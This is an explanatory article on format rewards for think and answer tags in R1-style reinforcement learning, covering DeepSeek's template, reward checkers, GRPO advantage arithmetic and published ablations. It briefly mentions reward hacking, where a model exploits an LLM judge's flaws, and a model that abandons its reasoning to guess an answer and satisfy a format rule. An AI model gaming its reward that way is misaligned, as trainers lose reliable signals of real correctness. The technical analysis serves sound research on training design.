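# Format rewards for thinking and answer tags in R1-style reasoning training

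## What a format reward is and where it came from

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses, a program scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. A format reward is the part of that score that depends only on a response's layout. It usually accompanies an accuracy reward, which a response earns when a program finds its final answer correct. The pairing spread through AI research after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published how it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to work through mathematics and programming problems at length before answering.

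Take the question "What is 17 + 25?" In the layout that DeepSeek asked for, a response has two parts, each between an opening and a closing marker:

| Markers | Text between them |
|---|---|
| Think tags | 17 plus 20 is 37, and 5 more makes 42. |
| Answer tags | 42 |

The markers are tags like those in a web page's source, with the word "think" or "answer" in angle brackets. For the accuracy reward, a program called an answer extractor finds the 42 at the end so that it can be compared with the correct answer. The sentence about 37 doesn't affect the result. For the format reward, a program looks for the think tags (in many later versions, for both pairs) and doesn't check whether the answer is correct. A response that ended in 43 would therefore still earn the format reward, but not the accuracy reward. A bare "42" would lose the format reward but could still earn the accuracy reward if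 the extractor found the number.

### Getting a text-completer to answer

Asking a language model to reason before it answers can help because the model predicts one word at a time, and each prediction draws on everything already written, so intermediate steps can make later ones easier. Hanada (2026) gives an example in *Deep Learning for Physicists*. Five apples cost $15, and someone buys six apples and two oranges, pays $50 and gets $20 back. What does one orange cost? In February 2025 ChatGPT, told to leave out the reasoning, answered $5. Asked to explain, it worked out the price of the apples first and reached the correct answer, $6. One chat is weak evidence, but Hanada also reproduces figures from an earlier experiment on arithmetic word problems, in which adding "Let's think about this logically" after the question raised accuracy from 17.7% to 74.5%.

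A prompt like that doesn't change the model. DeepSeek wanted training to produce the reasoning, and it started with a base model, which has learned only to continue text and has had no instruction tuning. A base model given only a question may answer it, or may continue with another question, as if writing an exam paper. The usual solution is a prompt template, which is fixed text placed around every question to make an answer the natural continuation. Most templates also describe the required format.

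Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, measured how much this matters. They gave several open models 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and had GPT-4o-mini classify each reply as either an attempt at an answer, however poor, or a mere continuation of the text. Without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, answered least often. R1-Zero's template raised its answering rate, as well as the rates of a Llama model and a smaller DeepSeek model.

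Reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, with no supervised examples of reasoning first, now goes by the name zero RL. For each question the model writes several complete responses, called rollouts; R1-Zero wrote 16. Because the questions have checkable answers, a program can mark the rollouts with no human reader involved. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who peer-reviewed DeepSeek's work for *Nature*, described the process in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. The model makes, say, 15 guesses, and the correct ones earn a reward. If all 15 are wrong, there is nothing to learn from. (That holds when correctness is the only thing that earns a reward.)

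DeepSeek turned the scores into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which compares each rollout with the others for the same question. A rollout's advantage is how far its reward is above or below the group's average, and it sets the direction and strength of the update. Above-average rollouts become more likely, and below-average ones less likely. Some older methods train a second network, typically as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO avoids this by using the group's average instead. Because GRPO compares whole responses, everything in a successful rollout becomes more likely, including any tags and, as Kambhampati points out, any tangents and dead ends on the way to the answer.

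### The R1-Zero recipe

DeepSeek printed its template in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The template describes a conversation between a user and an assistant in which the assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then provides the answer. It names the think and answer tags and shows them in use, with "reasoning process here" inside the first pair and "answer here" inside the second. The question follows, and then a label that opens the assistant's turn.

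DeepSeek deliberately limited the template's instructions to structure. It did not request reflection or a particular way of solving problems, because the researchers wanted to see what training would produce unprompted. The sample wording also lets a model simply copy "reasoning process here" between the tags. This is an example of placeholder thinking, a thinking section that contains no reasoning.

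The accuracy reward varies by subject. In mathematics, a program compares the final answer with a reference and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The model must put its answer in a specified format, such as a box, so that the comparison is reliable. For programming problems, a compiler helps test the code against prepared cases. DeepSeek's reasoning questions included about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in the sciences and 15,000 logic problems. The company left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to check.

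*DeepSeek-R1* spends a single sentence on what the format reward requires: the model must put its thinking process between the think tags. The revised edition of January 2026 then adds the two components at equal weight:

$$R_{\text{rule}} = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

The introduction to the same edition says the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Taken literally, that contradicts the equation. A correct response with think tags received a higher reward than an equally correct one without them, so R1-Zero was not trained on correctness alone. The introduction may mean that nobody graded the reasoning itself, which is true, since neither component of the reward depends on whether the steps make sense.

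Fixed rules compute both components. DeepSeek chose not to use a neural network as the judge, partly because a model may learn to exploit the judge's flaws over a long training run, a failure known as reward hacking.

During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% according to the January 2025 edition of the paper, and to 77.9% according to the revised edition. These results help explain why so many groups copied the recipe, including the format reward. But the run used both rewards together, so we can't tell from these results how much the format reward contributed.

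### What changed in DeepSeek-R1

R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and often mixed languages. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of supervised examples, a stage it called the cold start. To make them, researchers sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept the correct and readable ones. Human annotators and another model, DeepSeek-V3, then rewrote the reasoning in a more conversational style. Each example put the reasoning between special markers, followed by a summary for the reader. R1 therefore learned the layout from these examples before reinforcement learning began, instead of relying on a template and a reward as R1-Zero had.

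R1's first round of reinforcement learning added a language consistency reward, equal to the proportion of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. DeepSeek then ran a second round of supervised training on about 800,000 examples, followed by a final round of reinforcement learning that mixed reasoning questions with general requests such as creative writing and role-play. For the reasoning questions, DeepSeek went back to R1-Zero's rules. General requests have no answer that a program can check, so a learned reward model scored those responses, and DeepSeek brought back the format reward by adding it to that model's score.

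The effect of a format reward is hard to isolate in R1, because by the final round the model had seen hundreds of thousands of examples in the format DeepSeek wanted. The effect is easier to isolate in R1-Zero, since only the template and the reward pushed that model toward the format.

### Thinking tags, answer tags and `\boxed{}`

R1-Zero's format involved three markers, though later studies often refer to "the format" as if it were one thing. Thinking tags enclose the reasoning, and answer tags enclose the answer. The third marker, `\boxed{}`, is a command in the typesetting language LaTeX that draws a frame around a result. Answer tags and `\boxed{}` are both answer delimiters, which show where the final answer is.

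| Marker | Does the R1-Zero template ask for it? | Does the description of the format reward name it? | Role in the accuracy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking tags | Yes | Yes | None |
| Answer tags | Yes | No | None stated |
| `\boxed{}` | No | No | The paper's example of a format for mathematical answers |

The template doesn't mention a box, so that instruction presumably came with the question. Boxing is older than the rest of the format and began as a way to check answers, unrelated to how a model thinks. In December 2024, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) already described requiring final answers to some mathematics problems in a designated format, such as a box, so that rules could verify them. The answer tags soon disappeared from DeepSeek's own examples. The response it wrote to "How much is 5+4?" for R1's supervised data has reasoning between think tags, then a short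 solution ending in a boxed 9, with no answer tags.

Other groups kept the answer tags and extended the format reward to cover them. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) uses both of R1-Zero's rewards, but its format reward requires the whole template, including the answer tags. *SATQuest* (2025), a study of logic problems, does the same, with reward code adapted from Open-R1, a public code library from Hugging Face. One prompt in *PrAg-PO* (2026) includes instructions to use think tags, answer tags and `\boxed{}` together.

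A format reward doesn't require think and answer tags. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) marks the reasoning with `[Thinking]` and puts `####` before the answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a sample format reward that uses no tags. Part of the reward depends on whether the response contains the word "Step" or "Therefore", and the rest on whether the extractor can find a boxed or labelled answer.

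This makes format compliance, the share of responses that pass the format check, hard to compare between studies. A batch of responses with perfect think tags but no answer tags would score 100% under R1-Zero's description and 0% under a check that requires both pairs. Small differences in the template also affect compliance. The version of R1-Zero's template that Liu and colleagues used ends with the opening think tag, so the model only has to close it.

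Answer delimiters also make the format and accuracy rewards overlap. In *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* (2025), a response earns the accuracy reward only if the correct answer is inside the answer tags. Hanada similarly describes R1-Zero's accuracy reward for mathematics as a check on both the answer and its format. Under such a rule, measured accuracy can rise because a model has learned where to put answers it could already find. Think tags don't affect measured accuracy this directly. The difference matters most in experiments that reward only format, where the result may depend on whether the rewarded format includes the delimiter that the extractor needs.

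*Ring-Zero* (2026), an account of zero RL on a trillion-parameter model, compares two of these layouts. When the format reward required only think tags, responses grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat, because the model kept adding garbled text after its answer and never properly stopped. Requiring answer tags as well fixed the problem. But the stricter layout also required the response to end immediately after the closing answer tag, and *Ring-Zero* attributes the improvement to that stopping rule. The comparison doesn't show whether answer tags alone would have helped.

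## How the bonus is scored and how it changes the training update

A program checks whether each response has the chosen layout. It usually uses a regular expression, a short formula that describes a pattern of text, such as "an opening tag, then anything, then a closing tag". The program compares the response with the pattern and returns a number. Public checkers differ in the details of their patterns, so the same response can earn the full bonus from one and nothing from another.

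### How checkers read a response

TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, includes a checker named `think_format_reward`. According to Hugging Face's *Reward Functions*, it returns 1.0 if think tags enclose the reasoning and 0.0 otherwise. Mintlify, which hosts a guide to the library, prints the pattern. It must match the whole response, starting at the first character:

1. The response begins with the opening think tag.
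2. No other opening think tag appears anywhere after it.
3. Any amount of text follows, and then the closing think tag.
4. Any amount of text follows that.

In Hugging Face's tests for the function, a response with an empty thinking section should pass. Responses that should fail include one with no closing tag, one with a word before the opening tag, and one with a second thinking section nested in the first. The function does not check for answer tags.

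Open-R1's format reward is stricter. *Source code for maxent_grpo.rewards.basic* (d'Aliberti, 2025) gives a version labelled as compatible with it. The pattern requires all four tags in order, with a line break between each tag and the text it encloses, and another between the thinking and answer sections. R1-Zero's template shows its example on a single line, so a response that copied that layout would fail. A setting in the code lets the pattern stop at the end of any line, so extra text can follow the answer if it starts on a new line.

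Other checkers accept the pattern anywhere in the response. A script by mindchain, in *qwen-trainer-scripts / rewards.py*, searches for a reasoning section followed by an answer section and gives 1.0 if it finds them. *SCOPE* (2026) applies a similar search to multi-turn conversations. Its thinking score is the share of the model's turns that contain a thinking section, so a model that includes one in three of its four turns scores 0.75.

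A third design gives partial credit. Open-R1's tag-count reward, again in d'Aliberti's version, adds 0.25 for each of the four tags that appears exactly once with the expected line breaks, regardless of order. A missing closing tag therefore reduces the reward by a quarter instead of eliminating it.

The table applies these rules to answers to "What is 17 + 25?" The last column uses mindchain's pattern, but with think tags instead of reasoning tags.

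| Response | TRL | Open-R1 format | Open-R1 tag count | Search anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four tags, each on its own line | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four tags, everything on one line | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tags on their own lines, but "Sure!" comes first | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tags on their own lines, closing answer tag missing | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Think tags on their own lines, then a boxed 42 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
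| A bare 42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some projects combine the designs. *From Reasoning to Code* (2025), which trains models to write programs in Prolog, gives 0.125 for each required tag, 0.5 for an exact match with the template and another 0.5 if a looser pattern can extract the code. A response with stray text outside its tags can miss the exact-match reward and still receive the other two.

A checker can also fail because of text that the model didn't write. The Open-R1 team found that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained on its outputs) weren't earning the format reward, although other models learned the layout quickly. *Chat template foot gun with DeepSeek distilled models* (lewtun, 2025) explains that DeepSeek's prompt template already supplied the opening think tag. The checker ran only on the model's continuation, which had the closing tag but not the opening one,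 so the pattern could never match. Another team member suggested a simple fix, putting the missing tag back before running the check. Anyone who combines TRL's pattern with a template that ends in an opening think tag, such as Liu and colleagues' version of the R1-Zero template, will have the same problem.

### How much the layout is worth

Researchers have to decide how large the format reward should be relative to the reward for a correct answer. In R1-Zero, the two rewards have equal weight. *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't give the value of the format reward, but a correct answer in mathematics earns 1, so the format reward is presumably also 1.

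Many later schemes give a much smaller reward for format. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained a model on questions about what characters in stories believe. They gave 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for correct format, and they checked the answer only if the format was right, so a correct answer without the tags earned nothing. PyTorch documents a reward for Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, that gives 1.0 for a correct solution and 0.1 for a wrong one inside valid answer tags. A reward function in NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.environments.rewards* also has a default format score of 0.1.

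*Saliency-R1* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) splits the format reward by type of error. Its model, which picks out the most eye-catching objects in an image, earns 0.5 for producing exactly one well-formed thinking section and one answer section, and another 0.5 if the content of the answer uses the right tags for the task. The paper then averages this score with an accuracy score, so format and accuracy count equally, as in R1-Zero.

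Some schemes add several small format bonuses together. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) gives 2.0 points for a correct answer to a grade-school mathematics problem, 0.5 for having all the tags, 0.5 for the expected structure, 0.5 for including a number as the answer, and 0.1 each for non-empty reasoning and answer sections. A wrong answer can therefore score 1.7 of the 3.7 available points. *See Every Block Once* (2026) also gives 2.0 for correctness on such problems and adds four format rewards, but it extracts the answer only from inside the answer tags.

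*CLR-voyance* (2026), which trains models to support decisions about hospital patients, can reward format more than content. Its main reward, a score against a list of clinical criteria, is at most 1. Matching the full layout adds 1, and each of the four tags adds 0.25. A correctly formatted response that meets none of the criteria would therefore earn 2, twice as much as an untagged response that meets them all. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 3 for properly paired tags and 0.5 for each of four tags, for a maximum of 5, and deducts 1 for each missing or repeated tag.

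| Scheme | Most a response can earn for its answer | Most it can earn for layout |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, in *DeepSeek-R1* | 1 | 1 |
| Sarangi and Salam | 1, only if the layout is right | 0.1 |
| PyTorch | 1 | 0.1, only if the answer is wrong |
| Li and colleagues, before averaging | 1 | 0.5 for structure + 0.5 for tag content |
| *CLR-voyance* | 1 | 2 |

GRPO transforms rewards before using them to update the model, which can give a bonus of 0.1 as much effect as a bonus of 1.

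### From rewards to advantages

For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, *DeepSeek-R1* defines the advantage of rollout $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The numerator is a response's reward minus the group's average, and the denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the group's rewards are spread. Dividing by the standard deviation puts every group on a common scale, whether its rewards differ by hundredths or by whole points.

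GRPO gives the same advantage to every token (a word or word fragment) in a response (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*). A bonus for layout therefore also affects the update to the tokens in the reasoning and the answer. A separate rule called clipping stops the update from changing a token's probability further once it has moved far enough.

The examples below use the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of rollouts. Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than that number and makes the advantages slightly smaller without changing their order.

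### One rollout of each kind

Suppose the model writes four responses to a question, covering every combination of right or wrong and formatted or unformatted.

| Rollout | Reward at equal weight | Advantage | Reward at weight 0.1 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, formatted | 2 | 1.41 | 1.1 | 1.09 |
| Right, unformatted | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Wrong, formatted | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.90 |
| Wrong, unformatted | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −1.09 |

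When the accuracy and format rewards have equal weight, the average reward is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71. The correct unformatted response and the wrong formatted one both receive the average reward, so their advantage is zero and neither affects the update. In a different group their advantage might not be zero, but it would still be the same for both, so training encourages a correct answer without tags no more than a wrong answer with them.

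At weight 0.1, correctness decides the sign of the advantage and layout only adjusts its size. For any weight $w$, the four advantages are

$$\frac{1+w}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}, \quad \frac{1-w}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}, \quad -\frac{1-w}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}, \quad -\frac{1+w}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}$$

in the order of the table. Equal weight is the tipping point: if $w$ is above 1, the wrong formatted response comes out ahead of the correct unformatted one.

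However, a small bonus doesn't guarantee that correct answers score higher than wrong ones. Under Sarangi and Salam's rule, which has a bonus of only 0.1, the same four responses receive 1.1, 0, 0.1 and 0. GRPO would turn those rewards into advantages of 1.73, −0.65, −0.43 and −0.65, so the correct unformatted response would rank below the wrong formatted one. (Sarangi and Salam used REINFORCE++, which compares rewards across the whole training batch instead of within each question's group, so their advantages would differ.) One of d'Aliberti's own reward functions gives the same reward, 0.05, to a wrong answer in perfect layout and a correct answer with no tags, because it cuts the reward for missing tags.

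### When every answer is wrong

If the question is too hard and all 16 rollouts are wrong, the model learns nothing from an accuracy reward alone. It can still learn from a format reward if the responses differ in layout.

Say that 15 of the 16 are formatted. With a bonus of $w$, those 15 earn $w$ and the odd one earns 0. The average is $15w/16$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{15}\,w/16$, so the advantages are

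$$A_{\text{odd}} = \frac{0 - 15w/16}{\sqrt{15}\,w/16} = -\sqrt{15} \approx -3.87, \qquad A_{\text{others}} = \frac{w - 15w/16}{\sqrt{15}\,w/16} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{15}} \approx 0.26$$

The weight has cancelled. A bonus of 1, 0.1 or 0.01 gives the same advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks in step with the bonus. (Software often adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation is no longer exact, but the difference is negligible unless the bonus is tiny too.)

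If all 16 rollouts in a group are formatted and only one is correct, the correct one gets an advantage of 3.87 and the others get −0.26. GRPO therefore pushes as hard against a single formatting error on a question that no rollout answers correctly as it does toward a single correct answer on a very hard question.

All 15 formatted responses are wrong, but each has a positive advantage, so training makes their mistaken reasoning a little more likely. Training probably reinforces the tags more consistently than the mistakes, because all 15 responses share the tags but may make different mistakes.

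The cancellation depends on the division. Dr. GRPO, a variant from Liu and colleagues, removes it, as Li and colleagues note. The advantage is then just the distance from the average:

| Bonus for layout | The unformatted rollout, without division | Each formatted rollout, without division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.94 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | −0.094 | 0.006 |

Without division by the group's standard deviation, a bonus of 0.1 has a tenth of the effect of a bonus of 1, as someone choosing 0.1 presumably expects. A lone correct answer in an otherwise identical group would get an advantage of 0.94, ten times the size of the negative advantage for the format lapse at weight 0.1. In standard GRPO, which includes the division, the weight matters only in groups where correctness varies as well as format.

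A single correct answer is enough to make the format reward's weight affect the advantages again. Suppose one rollout is correct and formatted, 14 are wrong and formatted, and one is wrong and unformatted. With a format weight of 0.1, the unformatted rollout's advantage is −0.64, much weaker than the −3.87 it would get if no rollout were correct. If format and correctness have equal weight, it is −2.83.

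### When every response is formatted

If all the rollouts in a group pass the format check, each reward rises by the same $w$. The average also rises by $w$, so the distances from the average and the standard deviation stay the same. The bonus therefore has no effect on any advantage, however large $w$ is. If the answers are also all correct or all wrong, the rewards are equal, so the advantages are zero and contribute nothing to the update. For this reason, Manning's *Improving GRPO for reinforcement learning*, the overview of a textbook chapter, recommends tracking the standard deviation of the advantages during training. When it falls to almost zero, the model is no longer learning from that batch.

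*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to argue that a GRPO reward should vary within a group whenever the responses differ in quality. A format reward varies only while the model is still inconsistent about layout. If each of 16 rollouts has the same independent chance of passing the format check, about 81% of groups contain at least one failure at 90% compliance, 15% at 99%, and under 2% at 99.9%. A rare failure can still get a strong push, so the bonus continues to discourage formatting errors after the model has learned the layout, but it no longer affects the update from most groups.

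This stage may be short for a model that picks up the layout quickly. Lewtun reported that Qwen and Llama models follow Open-R1's format "almost immediately". *From Reasoning to Code* likewise describes its format reward as an early-stage signal.

The bonus also cancels if every response fails the check. In the same discussion as lewtun's post, a member of the Open-R1 team described training the small model SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct with and without a warmup, which gradually increases the size of the updates at the start of training. With the warmup, the model learned to earn both rewards. In one run without it, the accuracy reward rose faster, but the format reward stayed at 0 and the model never learned the template. When no response passes, an all-or-nothing format reward can't help because there is no successful example to make more likely. Partial credit can still give the model something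 to learn from. If one of 16 wrong responses has a single correct tag and the others have none, a tag-count reward gives it 0.25, and GRPO turns that into an advantage of 3.87.

The format reward should therefore have most of its influence early in training, when layouts vary, and especially on questions the model can't yet solve, where only layout separates the responses. The same holds for questions it always solves, but a weak model starts with fewer of those. This conclusion depends on comparing responses within a group. Li and colleagues instead sample one response at a time and subtract the model's confidence (its average probability for the tokens it wrote) from the reward, so a correct layout keeps adding to the advantage even after every response has it.

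## The case for format rewards

A reward that acts mainly early in training can still be worth having if later steps depend on the layout it establishes. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek justifies the format reward by saying that think tags mark the reasoning explicitly, which makes it easier to interpret and analyse. The company also favours a set layout because boxed answers can be checked reliably. DeepSeek and others have since used the format in ways that suggest two more arguments for it. Once a program can separate the reasoning from the answer, later training can grade the answer alone. A format that specifies an ending can also teach the model to stop.

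DeepSeek gives reasons for the format reward but does not test them. The usual test is an ablation, which removes one component and compares the results. DeepSeek's appendix on training details includes an ablation of the language consistency reward, run on a distilled model with 7 billion parameters, but none of the format reward. Without the language consistency reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With it, the mixing stayed under control, mathematics scores held up, and coding scores fell slightly.

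### Reasoning that a reader can find

R1-style models can write thousands of words before they answer. Tags that separate the reasoning from the answer let readers skip straight to the answer or check the reasoning for mistakes. In *LMM-R1*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to answer questions about images as well as text. They call the format "crucial for readability and evaluating the reasoning quality".

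Tags make reasoning easy to locate but don't necessarily make it readable. R1-Zero's format reward didn't prevent the readability problems that DeepSeek later had to fix in R1. R1-Zero's summary for the user, which followed the reasoning, gave only the final answer, so when DeepSeek prepared examples for R1, it had DeepSeek-V3 write a readable solution based on the reasoning.

The tags probably added little to the analysis of R1-Zero. DeepSeek tracked ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first and became common only after step 8,000. Because the summaries were so short, counting these words over the full response gives almost the same result as counting them between the tags.

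The boundary between the reasoning and the answer matters more when the answer section includes its own explanation, as R1's does, or when software hides the reasoning from users. In those cases, a missing closing tag could show readers pages of rough work or hide the answer.

### An answer that a program can find

*Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) makes a recent case for format rewards on the grounds that they make answers easier to check. It prompts the model to reason in think tags and give a boxed answer, partly to make extraction more reliable. The reward weights accuracy at 0.9 and format at 0.1, and the paper describes the format term as a small incentive to produce parseable responses.

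Without a set place for the answer, it's easy to grade a response incorrectly. Suppose a model answers "What is 17 + 25?" with "42. Check: 42 − 25 = 17." An extractor that takes the last number in the response finds 17 and marks a correct answer wrong. An extractor that accepts the right number anywhere gives credit to a response that lists 41, 42 and 43. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from these grading errors.

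Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, compared training with and without a format reward. They started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images, and taught it to use five special tokens for visual operations such as drawing a line or marking a region. They then trained it with a variant of GRPO on a mixture of rewards and penalties, and removed some of these one at a time. The scores are averages on BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception:

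| Training setup | BLINK score |
|---|---|
| All rewards and penalties | 51.3 |
| No format reward | 50.0 |
| No penalty for long responses | 49.2 |
| No penalty for overusing the special tokens | 47.0 |

Without the format reward, the model produced parseable final answers less reliably. This may account for the whole 1.3-point drop, because the evaluation first used scripts to extract the answer and then a larger model to judge both the answer and its format. The result supports the argument from checking, but it doesn't show that the format reward improved the reasoning.

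An answer delimiter may not need its own reward, because a response can't receive the accuracy reward if the extractor can't find its answer. *InftyThink+* (2026) argues that a separate format reward is largely redundant for a model that reasons in rounds. After each round, a program extracts a summary and builds the next prompt from it. If the format breaks, the program can't continue and the attempt fails. *FrameThinker* (2025), on reasoning about long videos, omits the format reward partly because a malformed action already loses the accuracy reward.

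An accuracy reward can teach a model to box its answers only if the model sometimes answers correctly. On questions it always gets wrong, only a format reward can favour a boxed answer, so the case for a separate format reward is strongest for weak models and hard questions.

A more tolerant checker is another way to reduce the need for a format. Zhang and colleagues used one that converts the model's answer and the reference into comparable mathematical forms so that equivalent expressions can match, but it still has to find the answer first. A language model acting as judge can both find the answer and compare it with the reference. In its later stages, *Ring-Zero* used problems whose answers could take many valid forms, so it replaced rule matching with a judge, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, that received the model's response and the reference answer. Such a judge can presumably recognise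 an answer outside its tags, so reliable extraction was no longer much of a reason for the tag reward. *Ring-Zero* kept the reward anyway. But a judge takes far more compute than a regular expression, and a model in training may learn to exploit the judge, which was one of DeepSeek's reasons for using fixed rules.

### Grading only the answer

DeepSeek used a learned reward model to score R1's helpfulness on general requests, and applied it only to the final summary to minimise interference with the reasoning. If the reward model had also scored the reasoning and given higher scores to confident prose, training might have discouraged R1 from expressing doubt and rechecking its work. For harmlessness, DeepSeek scored both the reasoning and the summary, because harmful content could appear in either.

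The boundary between thinking and answer was also useful for evaluation. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard use a language model to compare responses, and such judges tend to favour longer ones. DeepSeek gave the judge only R1's final summary to reduce that bias.

*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* depends on the boundary even more directly. The researchers trained base models on mathematics and science along with everyday requests, using a reward model to score the everyday ones. The answers to those requests kept getting longer, without substantial reasoning to go with them. The researchers responded with a penalty based on $d$, the number of tokens in the answer minus the number in the thinking section. With their settings it is

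$$R_{\text{length}}^{\text{think}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } d \le 512 \\ (512 - d)/1536 & \text{if } 512 < d \le 2048 \\ -1 & \text{if } d > 2048 \end{cases}$$

A response with 100 tokens of thinking and a 900-token answer has $d = 800$ and a penalty of about −0.19, which the researchers then double. With 400 tokens of thinking, the same answer would incur no penalty. (A second penalty applies to any answer longer than 1,024 tokens.) The formula only counts tokens, so it rewards longer thinking sections whether or not the reasoning is good. A program can't compute the penalty without knowing where the thinking ends.

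Both projects needed the boundary, but a format reward isn't the only way to get one. R1 had already learned the layout from supervised examples, so the reward in its final round probably did more to preserve the layout than to teach it. The general-domain models began as base models and had no such examples, but even for them, a program could give the lowest possible score to any response it can't split into two parts. That would push the model to use the format without a separate reward term, much as in *InftyThink+*.

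### Learning to stop

A language model ends a response by producing an end-of-text token, a marker that makes the software stop generating text. If the model doesn't produce one, it keeps writing until it reaches a length limit. Base models are prone to this because in their training text, an answer to a question rarely ends a document.

The best evidence that a format reward can help is the ablation in *Ring-Zero*, from July 2026. The researchers ran it on Ling-2.5-flash-Base, which has 104 billion parameters and uses 7.4 billion of them for each token, because they couldn't afford ablations on their trillion-parameter model. They compared two rules:

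| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Think tags | Required | Required |
| Answer tags | Not required | Required |
| Text after the answer | Allowed | Not allowed |
| End-of-text token | Not required | Required straight after the closing answer tag |

Under Format A, the model kept writing garbled text after its answer, with no gain in reward. Format B prevented this, and the researchers used it in every stage of training.

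The way GRPO compares responses helps explain the failure. Under Format A, one correct response might end after 1,000 tokens, while another is identical up to that point but continues with 3,000 tokens of garbage. If the extractor finds both answers, both responses earn the full reward and get the same advantage, so the reward doesn't favour the one that stopped. The loss function in *Ring-Zero*'s first stage may have made this worse. It sums the update over every token without dividing by the length of the response, so the longer response has four times as many terms, and three quarters of them make garbage more likely.

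Format B breaks the tie, but the paper is inconsistent about how strongly. Its reward equation adds 1 for format to 1 for accuracy, so a correct response that never stopped would still earn 1, the same as a wrong response in perfect format. Elsewhere the paper says that only properly terminated responses receive any credit, which would reduce the correct but unterminated response to 0 and rank it below the wrong one. If training worked that way, Format B also made the accuracy reward conditional on the format, which may have contributed to the improvement.

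The experiment compares two format rules but includes no run without a format reward. A model rewarded only for accuracy might have produced the same garbage or stopped sooner. The ending rule could also work without the tags, since a program can withhold the accuracy reward from any response that lacks an end-of-text token.

A length penalty is another option. When Guo and colleagues removed theirs but kept the format reward, responses became 43.8% longer. Their format reward covered only the form of the final answer, so, like Format A, it did not reward brevity. Software can also cut a response off as soon as the closing answer tag appears. This saves computation, but the model still has to learn to write the tag, and it may never learn to produce the end-of-text token.

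Requiring a strict ending may encourage guessing. *Ring-Zero* describes a behaviour that the researchers call "context anxiety", in which the model abandons its reasoning near the length limit and guesses so that it can complete the format. In their example, the model is asked how many triangles there are in a 10 × 10 grid with one diagonal drawn across it. It starts to count, decides to make "an educated guess" because of the time it has spent, and answers 20. The correct answer is 110, because any two of the 11 grid points on the diagonal are corners of two triangles. According to the researchers, the model guesses because an incomplete response earns nothing while a guess might be right. Under their reward equation, even a wrong guess would earn 1 for its format. Their explanation is plausible, but there is no mention of a length limit in the excerpt they print, and they report no experiment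 that varies the reward to see whether the guessing stops.

### What became redundant at a trillion parameters

The same paper contains a claim that seems to count against format rewards. On the 104-billion-parameter model, the researchers needed a hand-designed reward to get well-structured reasoning and self-checking. They write that such devices became "completely redundant" at a trillion parameters. The larger model divided its work into numbered steps with headings, tried alternative methods and checked its results without a reward for doing so. In one example, it derived a probability formula, then confirmed that the formula gave 1 at the point where it must.

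That claim concerns how the model organises its reasoning inside the thinking section. The reward for think and answer tags stayed on throughout training at both sizes, so the paper offers no evidence that a trillion-parameter model would adopt the tags, or stop on time, without a reward. It also does not show that a model of that size needs one, because the comparison of Formats A and B used only the smaller model. A larger model might pick up the format from the prompt alone.

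### Whether a prompt would be enough

*PrAg-PO* tests whether prompt instructions can replace the format reward. Its method trains one model on many prompt templates. Some prescribe think and answer tags, some prescribe a separate section in which the model checks its work, and some specify only the format of the final answer. Each template that prescribes tags has a matching format reward, which gives partial credit for each tag regardless of order. The ablation kept the templates but rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only for correct answers.

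The model largely ignored the instructions and wrote in its own free-form style, so describing a layout did not reliably produce it, at least for a model of this size. Accuracy was consistently lower than with the format rewards, and training collapsed after about 1,500 steps, whereas the model trained with the rewards was still improving after more than 2,000.

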